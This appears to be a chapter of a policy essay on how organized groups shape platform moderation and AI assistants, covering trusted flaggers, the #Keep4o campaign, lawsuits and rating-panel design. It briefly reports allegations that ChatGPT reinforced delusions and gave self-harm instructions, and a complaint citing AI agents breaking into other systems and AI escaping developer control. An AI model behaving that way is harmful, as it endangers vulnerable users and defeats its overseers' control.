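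Police also send platforms reports that are not legally binding. Britain set up a counterterrorism unit for this purpose in 2010, and Europol, the EU's police agency, followed in 2015. Officers look for terrorist propaganda, send the platform a link and ask it to check the material against its own terms. Europol reported that platforms had removed well over four-fifths of the material it referred up to the end of 2017. The high rate could mean that officers are good at identifying material that breaks the terms, or that companies hesitate to refuse the police. An independent reviewer would have to check a sample of the removed posts to find out which.

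### The dispute over state influence

Government agencies normally need legal authority to order a platform to remove content. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* argues that formal orders come with judicial oversight and a public record of each request, and that an agency acting as a trusted flagger can seek much the same result without either. A police unit without the power to issue orders may still be investigating the person whose post it reports. Trusted flagger status also has no end date, so an agency could keep it after a change of government. The Initiative wants to exclude law enforcement entirely and make other government flaggers reapply every two years.

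The Commission accepted part of this argument in draft guidelines in May 2026. It recommended that authorities that can order removals should not also be trusted flaggers, because a platform might not know which role they were writing in. It made an exception for a department that lacks such powers and has enough autonomy from the rest of the authority.

Five months later the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek trusted flagger status. Frontex would monitor public posts about people smuggling, unauthorized border crossings and disinformation. It would report illegal content to platforms and could ask national authorities to order its removal. A coalition of 28 rights groups replied that platforms would treat its notices as "proxy takedown orders." The Commission maintains that the proposal respects the separation because Frontex would only request orders, not issue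 them. But a platform that rejected a notice would know that an order might follow, so the groups' worry seems justified. As Jahangir notes, no current trusted flagger is an EU agency or a law enforcement body.

Governments can also influence flaggers that are formally private. In October 2024 Germany's coordinator, the Federal Network Agency, approved REspect! as the country's first trusted flagger. REspect! is a reporting office run by a youth foundation in Baden-Württemberg. The agency's president, Klaus Müller, announced that platforms could now remove illegal content, hate and fake news quickly and without bureaucratic hurdles. Much hateful or false speech is legal in Germany. Critics, including Wolfgang Kubicki, then a vice president of the federal parliament, accused the agency of enabling censorship. They also objected that REspect! received public money and that Müller was a Green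 politician.

Müller replied that REspect! could report only content it believed to be illegal, that platforms would decide what to remove and that the courts would make the final decision. Article 22 supports him on the first two points. Platforms must also give reasons to people whose posts they remove, and those people can complain to the platform, go to an outside dispute body or sue. The critics had a stronger case about funding. Article 22 requires flaggers to be independent of platforms but does not mention independence from governments. The Commission's draft guidelines would have coordinators check for political influence, but the Global Network Initiative complains that the guidelines do not explain how.

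Germany later added a consumer federation, an association of online retailers and HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, as trusted flaggers, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. In December 2025 the US State Department barred HateAid's two leaders from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to suppress speech.

### Unequal capacity and over-removal

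One of the flaggers that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed spent six to seven months and more than 200 staff hours on its application. That is more than five weeks of full-time work for one employee, which a trade association can absorb more easily than a charity with a staff of three. Trusted flagger status comes with no money, and flagging also takes time, because staff must document each case, send it through a different form on each platform and track the reply. Another interviewee knew of organizations that had not applied because they would not be paid.

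Sekwenz and colleagues worry that causes without a flagger will stay neglected while the public believes the law already protects them. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warned in its *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) that the reporting duties would burden smaller groups most. Regulators could reduce the imbalance by paying some of the costs, though public funding would draw the same objection that REspect! faced from its critics.

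EDRi also wanted coordinators to reject copyright holders, arguing that the industry had a long history of false claims, gained from quick removals and faced little or no penalty for mistakes. Regulators evidently disagreed, given how many anti-piracy groups they have approved. Platforms may also have more reason to remove a reported post than to keep it. A court may hold them responsible if they keep an illegal post after an expert has reported it, while the author of a legal post they remove by mistake will often just give up.

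The best reply to the worry about over-removal is that the system is small. Even if all 3,500 actions in the platforms' reports had been mistakes, they would be a tiny part of what platforms remove. The small scale does not address the worry about state influence, because a government would need only a few notices to silence a few critics. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) points to annual reports and the threat of losing trusted flagger status as safeguards against misuse, but both work only after the fact.

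### Advice at Twitter, binding rulings at Meta

Trusted flaggers report individual items, while a stakeholder council can comment on a company's rules and products, so its input relates more directly to the defaults of a shared AI.

Twitter created its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. By 2022 about 100 outside organizations and experts belonged to it, including groups concerned with child abuse, suicide and hate speech. They advised the company without pay and had no vote. In December 2022, about six weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dissolved the council by email shortly before a scheduled meeting. Three members had resigned a few days earlier. The remaining members, who had spent years building relationships with Twitter's staff, immediately lost their access.

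Meta gave its Oversight Board much more power. The board reviews decisions about particular posts and accounts, and Meta must carry out its rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta only has to reply. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, so it cannot close the board simply by announcing it, though it could decline to add more money.

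The board took its first cases in 2020. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions. In its best-known ruling, in May 2021, the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but found that Meta had been wrong to make it indefinite. Meta then set the suspension at two years. More than 9,000 people and organizations had sent the board comments on the case, so a body whose members are invited can also take comments from the public.

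The board's rulings on single cases are binding, but they have not given it control of Meta's policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. A ruling about one post can also affect similar posts, but Meta decides how far to extend it.

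An equivalent board for an AI assistant would have a harder job, because a social network can restore a post but an assistant may never give the same answer twice. A ruling would have a lasting effect only if it changed the behavior specification or the training data, and Meta kept the final say over decisions of that kind.

### Councils and consultations at AI companies

OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Its eight members specialize in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and advise the company on what healthy use of AI looks like. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. The council's power is therefore similar to that of Twitter's council, although its members serve as individual experts, not as representatives of organizations. A coalition that wanted influence through this council would have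 to persuade a member or hope that OpenAI appointed a sympathizer.

The announcement of a council is evidence that its members have access to the company, but showing that they affected a model requires identifying a suggestion, finding the change that followed and measuring a difference in the model's behavior. OpenAI came closer to this later the same month, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. More than 170 mental health clinicians had written ideal answers, reviewed the company's definitions of good and bad behavior, and rated the model's replies. OpenAI estimated that the resulting update reduced unsatisfactory answers about psychosis, self-harm and emotional dependence by 65% to 80%.

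In difficult conversations, clinicians found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of their ratings. The clinicians' contribution to the improvement is hard to isolate because the company had also changed the model in other ways. The company also measured success by standards that clinicians had helped to write. Even so, the clinicians supplied material that could be used directly in training, unlike a council that meets to discuss principles.

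Anthropic has consulted more widely on values, including with religious and cross-cultural groups. Those dialogues led to a tool that reminds Claude of its ethical commitments. The tool is unusually direct evidence that an invited conversation can affect a model's behavior, though part of the effect may come from pausing. But it was meant to help a model keep the values it already had, so it does not show that a religious group changed those values.

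Anthropic also asked outside experts to comment on the constitution it published in January 2026, and said it would probably consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions. Readers cannot tell which passages changed because of outside comments. A company can invite clergy and scholars to represent religious traditions, and associations to represent professions. People who follow no religion, or who only use the assistant for their work, have no obvious representative. A developer can hear from them through randomly selected panels, but a panelist who answers questions for an afternoon will rarely have the standing of a religious leader.

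### Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, got an advisory role at Meta by suing the company. In April 2025 he filed a defamation case over false statements by Meta's chatbot, including a claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The two sides settled in August, and Meta agreed that he would advise it on political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, they said Meta had made great progress on accuracy and bias since it began working with him.

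The settlement proves that he gained access, but not that he changed the chatbot. Both parties had reasons to describe the arrangement as a success, and neither published tests comparing the chatbot's answers before and after his advice. Meta also had the same goal before he sued. When it released Llama 4 on April 5, more than three weeks before the lawsuit, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left on contested political and social topics and that it wanted to remove bias from its own. He may have given Meta some examples and political cover for a change it already wanted to make.

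Starbuck's case also complicates the argument about coalitions, because he did not need his large online following to send ratings or sign anything. He had a personal grievance strong enough to justify a lawsuit, much like the rare user in Oliver and Marwell's account who will take on the whole effort alone. Conservatives who share his view of chatbots may benefit without having contributed. But nobody elected him to represent them, and Meta could not learn from one adviser how many of its users agreed with him.

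### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be strange if their main purpose were to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains that legislators care about more issues than they have time for, so lobbyists offer friendly legislators free research, political intelligence and drafting. Those legislators then do more on the lobbyists' issues without having changed their minds.

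The same reasoning applies to a developer's staff. Suppose a team has T hours to improve an assistant's answers on two subjects. Improving one answer takes c₁ hours on the first subject and c₂ hours on the second, and outsiders do a share s of the work on the first. The team can improve x₁ and x₂ answers as long as

$$(1-s)\,c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 \le T$$

Suppose T is 1,000 hours and improving each answer takes 100 hours. A team that splits its time equally between pesticides and household budgeting improves five answers on each. If the beekeepers' association then does 80% of the work on pesticides by collecting studies, writing test questions and drafting better answers, the team spends 20 hours on each of those answers. With the same split, it improves 25 answers on pesticides and still five on budgeting.

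The team could instead keep to five answers on pesticides, which would now take 100 hours, and use the other 900 hours to improve nine answers on budgeting. The beekeepers' help would then have improved answers on a subject they do not care about. Hall and Deardorff compare lobbying to a matching grant, which encourages the recipient to spend more on one use of a budget by making it cheaper. A lobby therefore does best by helping someone who already wants to work on its issue.

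Trusted flaggers give platforms a subsidy of this kind. They find illegal content, gather the evidence and explain the law at their own expense. One of Sekwenz and colleagues' interviewees complained that platforms with huge profits were handing their responsibility to outsiders. The relationship usually differs from lobbying in that platforms cannot choose their trusted flaggers, and some flaggers describe platforms as obstructive. Google's voluntary program, in which the company picks its partners, is closer to Hall and Deardorff's theory.

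The theory also explains why organized groups get access even when a company doesn't intend to favor them. A developer's staff can use 200 tested questions from a professional association the day they arrive, whereas 200 angry messages from separate users would take days to read, and many would describe the same problem badly. Choosing the association is a reasonable way to save time, but the staff will then know most about the problems of people represented by associations.

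Subsidized information can be accurate and still mislead. Every question the beekeepers write may be fair, but they have no reason to write any about crops lost to insects. Watchdog groups that test chatbots choose their questions similarly. The developer could also ask farmers for questions, and farmers, who have associations too, would probably provide them. Home gardeners also use pesticides but would be harder to reach.

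The beekeepers stated their real preferences and supplied true information, so this kind of influence is not manipulation as voting theorists define it. But free labor is of little use to a team that does not want the work done, so a group whose aims conflict with the developer's has more to gain from bad publicity or a lawsuit.

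## Public campaigns and lawsuits aimed at AI developers

In August 2025, OpenAI wanted to move ChatGPT users to a newer model, but some wanted to keep the old one, GPT-4o. They had little to offer the company in return, so they complained publicly under the hashtag #Keep4o. Their campaign is probably the best-documented attempt by ordinary users to make an AI developer reverse a decision about a model. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o within days but withdrew it six months later.

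### Six months of #Keep4o

On Thursday, August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI also removed the menu for choosing a model and instead used software to send each question to one of several versions of GPT-5. Many users complained on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back.

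GPT-4o came back only for paying subscribers, who had to turn on a setting that showed older models. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Altman said usage would guide how long it stayed available. The dispute resumed in late September, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever model the user had selected.

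On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Users circulated petitions and posted more under the hashtag around that date than at any other time, but the company kept to its schedule. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying customers, had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm.

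### Who posted, and how often

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and 55% of those accounts posted only once. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one of them wrote 79.

Fifty of the 381 accounts (13%) posted more than five times each, and Lai's totals imply that they wrote between 44% and 69% of the posts. Posting was less concentrated than on American Twitter as a whole, where the most active tenth of adult users wrote 80% of the tweets. However, nine days may be too short for a dedicated core to post far more than the others, and some of the accounts may not have been individual people, since Lai kept posts from automated accounts.

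Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Leaving out replies and reposts, Wu found 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, or about ten per account. An average can't show whether a small core did most of the work. Of the posts clear enough to classify, Wu assigned each to at most one main theme:

| Main theme | Share of posts |
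|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and whether to trust it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Collective action, such as sharing petitions | 10.9% |
| User rights and the governance of AI | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| Changes to how the model behaved | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI managed the transition | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

Collective action accounts for about 26 posts a day worldwide. The true share may be higher, because each post could count under only one theme, even if it told a personal story and also linked to a petition. The figures are provisional because Wu sorted the posts with a language model, GPT-4o mini, and has so far checked its reliability only on users' reasons for wanting GPT-4o, in a sample of 200 posts.

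The demands went beyond the one in the hashtag. Among posts with a specific demand, 42% called for OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, 46% called for the company to explain its decisions and answer for them, and only 1% called for compensation or a similar remedy.

### Why the first protest worked

There was very little organization in the first three days to explain OpenAI's reversal. Much of the early anger appeared on Reddit, where Altman was taking questions about GPT-5, so OpenAI itself had given unhappy users a place to gather. Neither Lai nor Wu studied Reddit, and Lai's nine days of data extend past the reversal. Their studies are therefore better evidence about the movement that grew out of the protest than about the pressure OpenAI faced that weekend.

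OpenAI may have feared losing money. Ticong reports that several people announced they had canceled their subscriptions, though OpenAI has not published the number of cancellations. Bringing GPT-4o back only for paying customers fits that concern. But Altman was also warning of a shortage of computing capacity, which could also explain why OpenAI didn't offer the old model to everyone.

OpenAI also botched the release. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. The software that picked a version of GPT-5 had been down for part of the rollout, which he said made the new model seem "way dumber". OpenAI doubled some usage limits and promised to show which model was answering. Those changes would have pleased many users with no attachment to GPT-4o, so the company was evidently responding to more than that model's fans.

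Comparing the two removals helps to some extent:

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | About two weeks |
| Replacement | GPT-5, with faulty software for picking a version | GPT-5.2, with an adjustable tone |
| Who lost access | Most ChatGPT users | The 0.1% who chose GPT-4o each day |
| Posts under the hashtag | An early peak | The highest peak in eight months |
| Result | Restored for paying users within days | Retired on schedule |

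The February campaign was larger and more practiced than the August one but failed, so organization alone doesn't explain the success in August. OpenAI may have given in then because it regretted a bad release or because it feared cancellations. Comparing the two campaigns can't separate these explanations, because by February OpenAI had corrected its mistakes and also had far fewer cancellations to fear. The explanations also overlap, since a company regrets a bad release partly because customers leave.

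### What the 0.1% figure leaves out

OpenAI measured GPT-4o's popularity after users had needed to change a setting to reach the model for almost six months, so the 0.1% figure understates the support it had in August. If the figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it also includes people on the free version, who could not choose GPT-4o. If, for example, one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. The model's share of use before August would overstate its support, because most people use whatever model they are given.

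Platformer put ChatGPT's audience in August 2025 at 700 million users a week, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people, more than a hundred times the number of accounts in Wu's data. Fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day, but even if the daily audience were only a third as large, well over nine in ten of the people who still chose GPT-4o probably never wrote an original post under the hashtag. As Olson would have expected, most of the model's supporters left the campaigning to others.

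### Exit and voice

Both researchers draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described two ways to respond when an organization gets worse. Customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When customers leave, the company loses money but doesn't learn what went wrong. It can learn that from complaints, but they are easy to ignore unless the people complaining might also leave. Loyalty can keep customers around long enough to complain.

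Hirschman worried that the customers who care most about quality would be the first to leave, taking the best complaints with them. Nearly the opposite happened with GPT-4o, because no competitor could offer the model. One user in Lai's sample, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui." Switching to another company's chatbot doesn't help someone who feels that way, so the only remaining option is to press OpenAI to reverse its decision. Wu's figure of 2.3% for posts about alternatives fits this account, although people who had happily switched to another assistant had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o.

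After February 13, programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other software use its models. But on February 17, OpenAI withdrew the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, leaving an older version from November 2024.

Leaving was much easier for the users who objected to OpenAI's military contract two weeks after the retirement. Their complaint was about the company rather than the loss of a particular model, so a rival's assistant was a good substitute.

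The threat of exit depends on how many people might leave as well as on how strongly they feel. Suppose n subscribers want an old model, a share q of them would cancel without it, each brings in a monthly profit of m, and keeping the model available costs K a month. A company interested only in profit keeps the model if

$$nqm > K$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each subscriber is worth $10 a month to the company (m) and that keeping the model available costs $1 million a month (K). If 10 million subscribers want the model in August and 2% of them would cancel without it, the company would lose $2 million a month, so it restores the model. By February, only 500,000 subscribers still want it. They are more devoted, and 10% would cancel, but the company would lose only $500,000 a month, so it retires the model. A campaign can therefore become more intense as its bargaining position weakens.

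Altman's promise to be guided by usage made this worse for the campaign, because it would have benefited most from large numbers of people choosing GPT-4o every day. Doing so attracts no attention, and each person could leave it to others. The campaign's success may also have hurt it. If complaints made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, they gave less devoted users a reason to switch. OpenAI then cited the shift to GPT-5.2 as a reason to retire GPT-4o.

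### A large group that did not stay passive

Thousands of strangers campaigned, without being paid or threatened, for a result that would benefit every admirer of GPT-4o, including those who posted nothing. According to Olson, a latent group should not do this without selective incentives, which reward members who contribute or penalize those who don't. The case doesn't refute him outright, because some users had more than a small stake. They had built their work around the model or thought of it as a friend. Lai found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of the posts and of practical dependence in 13%, with 6% showing both.

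The removal also spared users most of the usual effort of noticing a change and agreeing on a demand, because everyone affected lost the same thing on the same day and knew who was responsible. Nearly half of the replies in Lai's sample went to Altman or OpenAI. Users get no such signal from a default that quietly steers them toward certain brands, so #Keep4o is weak evidence that they would mobilize against it.

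Having the choice taken away may have mattered as much as losing the model. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of those that did not. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% did. Psychologists call this reactance, a tendency to resist when somebody takes away a freedom. Lai treats these numbers as associations. A simpler explanation would be that people who think in terms of rights tend to describe a removal as coercion.

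Posting can also be worth the small effort even if OpenAI never reads it, because someone who writes a farewell to a lost companion gets to express grief and perhaps hear from people who feel the same way. This is close to Bennett and Segerberg's connective action, in which people spread a cause through their personal stories. This motivation works less well for the dull parts of a campaign, such as keeping up pressure between crises, and Wu found that activity rose and fell with events.

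OpenAI's statement that the feedback shaped later models is the best evidence that the users influenced shared AI. The company made this statement while taking away the model they had asked for, so it had a reason to show that it had listened. But within days of GPT-5's release, Altman had promised to make it warmer, and the later changes match what people had complained about. Some of these changes altered the models for everyone, while others, such as a choice of tones, gave more warmth only to people who wanted it.

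Neither study contains evidence that the campaigners misstated their preferences, so this was influence rather than manipulation. Wu records posts from users who resented being dismissed as fake accounts or spam. It is more doubtful that the campaigners spoke for other users, since people who were content with GPT-5's cooler manner had no reason to campaign. OpenAI regarded the new model's lower levels of unhealthy "emotional reliance" as an improvement.

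### Suing over the same behavior

While some users were asking OpenAI to preserve a companion they valued, others were suing it over conversations they said were far too supportive. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases that the court consolidated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, causing psychological harm to users or their families.

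The court issued its order on February 3, ten days before GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in explaining the retirement, but the lawsuits may have made the company less willing to keep a model that people loved for its warmth. Both groups were tiny minorities of ChatGPT's users with a lot at stake, and they wanted nearly opposite things.

An injured person who sues has an incentive that the #Keep4o campaigners lacked, because any damages go only to the plaintiffs. If the case also pushes the company to make its assistant safer, every other user benefits without having paid a lawyer. Advocacy groups try to make such safety changes more likely. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* announces a framework, published in May 2026, for remedies that courts could apply to the design of chatbots and social media. Robby Starbuck's earlier settlement with Meta showed that a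 lawsuit over one person's injury can lead to advice on how a chatbot treats politics in general.

### Asking a court to stop everyone

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing or deploying new frontier models, the most advanced kind. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) names the groups as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative.

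The advocacy groups suing large AI companies relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. That is probably why the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They object to five practices, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

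The groups needed lawyers and a legal theory, but not a large number of supporters. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the case with another law firm and a legal nonprofit that specializes in science and technology. The evidence was fairly easy to collect because much of it was already public. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports of AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems. It also quotes the companies' own executives, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

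In Olson's terms, the four groups are paying the whole cost of a lawsuit whose outcome would affect everybody. If new models are as dangerous as the groups allege, other people can free-ride on the lawsuit and be safer. If the suit succeeds, people who want the new models would lose them, with no say except through the companies' lawyers. A judge is supposed to decide the case on the law and the evidence, not on how many people support each side, so a small group gains more from a lawsuit than from a petition.

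The lawsuit has had no visible effect yet. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling and no response from the defendants the day after the filing. The companies would also find it hard to grant the demand voluntarily. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o by turning an existing model back on, but the nonprofits are asking five rivals to give up the products they compete on.

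Other plaintiffs had already sued because they thought AI companies were moving too slowly. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that the alleged agreement could harm people who pay for subscriptions. Both sets of plaintiffs say they are protecting the public, but the companies would struggle to satisfy one group without provoking the other.

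Governments can bring such cases without recruiting anyone, since taxpayers fund them. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which an OpenAI spokesperson said that, after that filing, the company paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until more safeguards were in place. Florida's request was still pending in November, and the order of events does not show that the filing caused the pause.

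## Channel designs that limit organized groups

A developer controls its own input channels, though not who sues it or what people post about it. It decides who may rate answers, how much one person's ratings count, and how to combine ratings that disagree. Several designs would limit an organized minority's influence through these channels, but most of them stop one kind of organized influence and allow another.

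### Random panels

An organized group that makes up 0.5% of an assistant's users could supply a third of the ratings in an open channel. In a random panel of 1,000 users, it can expect only five seats, however keen its members are, and has a little over a 1% chance of getting more than ten.

That calculation assumes everyone invited accepts, but in practice most people refuse. The organizers of Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' panel that met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people volunteered for 110 places. If 6% of ordinary users accepted an invitation and every member of the organized group did, the group would get about 77 of the 1,000 seats instead of five. Quotas for age, gender or income would not correct this, because they don't cover membership of a beekeepers' association. Paying panelists and keeping the task short should help more, because both make ordinary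 people more likely to accept.

Organizers could also pressure the people chosen in the draw. This is a bigger risk for an assembly that meets over several weekends than for an online survey whose participants never learn each other's names. Keeping the names secret protects panelists but prevents outsiders from checking that the draw was fair.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did with panels

Anthropic ran the best-known early experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They sought about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions, to vote on possible rules for a chatbot or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

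In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) then trained a model on the resulting rules. They believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced public input. It showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on language and math. This was a research model, but Anthropic later added one rule from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

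OpenAI's panels have been more directly connected to its written rules. Pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some of the February 2025 changes to its Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In the larger survey that August, participants disagreed with the Model Spec mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its wording on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica.

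OpenAI did not simply follow the panel, partly because participants judged single answers and so had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people could request political messages tailored to particular readers. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Because the company reviews the panel's views before changing the Spec, an organized group cannot control the Spec by capturing the panel, but the company can also ignore a panel that no group has captured.

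Staff also chose the prompts that participants saw, which gave staff considerable influence over what the panel could say. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

A panel of 1,000 can also have only a small number of people rating each prompt. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published data from the same participants, who had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts, with an average of about 17 people for each. A group with 0.5% of the seats would have no members on more than 90% of the prompts, but where it did have a member, that person would be one of about 17 raters.

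The scoring also gave participants a reason to exaggerate. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants could write their own criteria, which nobody else rated. Someone who gave their own criterion a 10 therefore gave it as much weight as a criterion that 16 people had rated 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. Hitzig and colleagues offer the scores as a diagnostic tool, so nobody had much to gain from exaggerating. They warn that a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt, often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

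In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described collective alignment as a form of public feedback that the company was investing in.

### One dishonest rater

People selected at random can still answer dishonestly. Suppose five raters rate how cautious an assistant should be about pesticides, from 0 to 100, and the developer has to settle on one number. It could use the mean or the median, which is the middle rating.

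| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All honest: 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| One exaggerates: 2, 4, 5, 6, 100 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Two exaggerate: 2, 4, 5, 100, 100 | 42.2 | 5 |
| Three coordinate: 2, 4, 100, 100, 100 | 61.2 | 100 |

If five raters each report a number, one who wants 8 and is already above the median can pull the mean far upward by reporting 100, but this leaves the median unchanged. If three of the five coordinate, they can set the median to any value.

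Kleine Buening and colleagues tried to build this resistance into RLHF. They start from the problem that a rater can gain by lying when a method adds up raters' preferences. Suppose one rater cares only about warnings and another only about brevity. Answer A is worth half a point to each, while answer B is worth three-quarters of a point to the first and nothing to the second. If both are honest, A wins by 1 point to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike brevity as strongly as she likes warnings, A's reported total falls to half a point and B wins. She gains a quarter of a point from the lie, and the other rater loses half a point.

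Their result about overstating an irrelevant preference shows that the worst-case damage can be far greater than this. A fully strategyproof method would ensure that raters never gain by lying, but they prove that with k raters, any such method will in some cases deliver no more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare (the raters' average benefit), or 1% for 100 raters.

The proof treats training as an election. By a classic result in voting theory, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and those options may be nearly worthless to everyone. This is the worst case, and a strategyproof method could do much better on ordinary questions. But no method can guarantee both honesty and good results without further assumptions.

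Kleine Buening and colleagues add two main assumptions. The first is that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, such as caution and length. The second is that the developer can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for real assistants because a more cautious answer is usually longer.

Their method first estimates each rater's weights separately, along with a margin of error. For each feature it then takes the median weight across raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers every set of medians consistent with the margins of error and picks the behavior that does best under the least favorable set. With high probability, the most a single rater can gain by lying is

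$$c\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and c is a constant. The factor κ is large when a rater's comparisons cover the assistant's possible behaviors poorly. The method is only approximately strategyproof, but if κ stays the same, quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the possible gain.

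The method's loss of welfare has two parts. One shrinks as more raters join. The other is proportional to the number of raters divided by the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so if the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this part from growing. Google's engineers gave about one rating for every two people in nine weeks. A method that has to estimate every rater's preferences separately is therefore much better suited to a paid panel than to a rating button.

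### Why coalitions get past the median

The guarantee covers only a single rater who lies while everyone else's reports stay the same, so a coalition can get around it without bribing anyone.

Suppose five raters decide by majority vote on three changes to an assistant. Each of the first three raters wants a different change, worth 10 points to that rater, and mildly dislikes the other two, losing 1 point for each that passes. The last two raters mildly dislike all three changes. If everyone votes honestly, each change loses four to one. No rater can gain by lying alone, because one extra vote still leaves a change losing three to two. But if the first three raters agree to vote for one another's changes, all three changes pass three to two, and each of those raters gains 8 points overall.

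Legislators call this logrolling. Whether it does harm depends on how much the other two raters lose. Here they lose only 3 points each, but they could have lost far more. Such deals are easier to make within an association because its members already know each other and can check afterward who kept to them.

The median doesn't stop a group from turning out in large numbers either. If a group supplies a share α of the reports and they all lie at one extreme, the median moves to the point that a fraction

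$$\frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}$$

of the other participants fall short of. For a group that supplies a third of the reports, the fraction is three-quarters. The assistant would be as cautious as the most cautious quarter of other raters want, even if every member of the group was telling the truth.

### Counting votes and ignoring intensity

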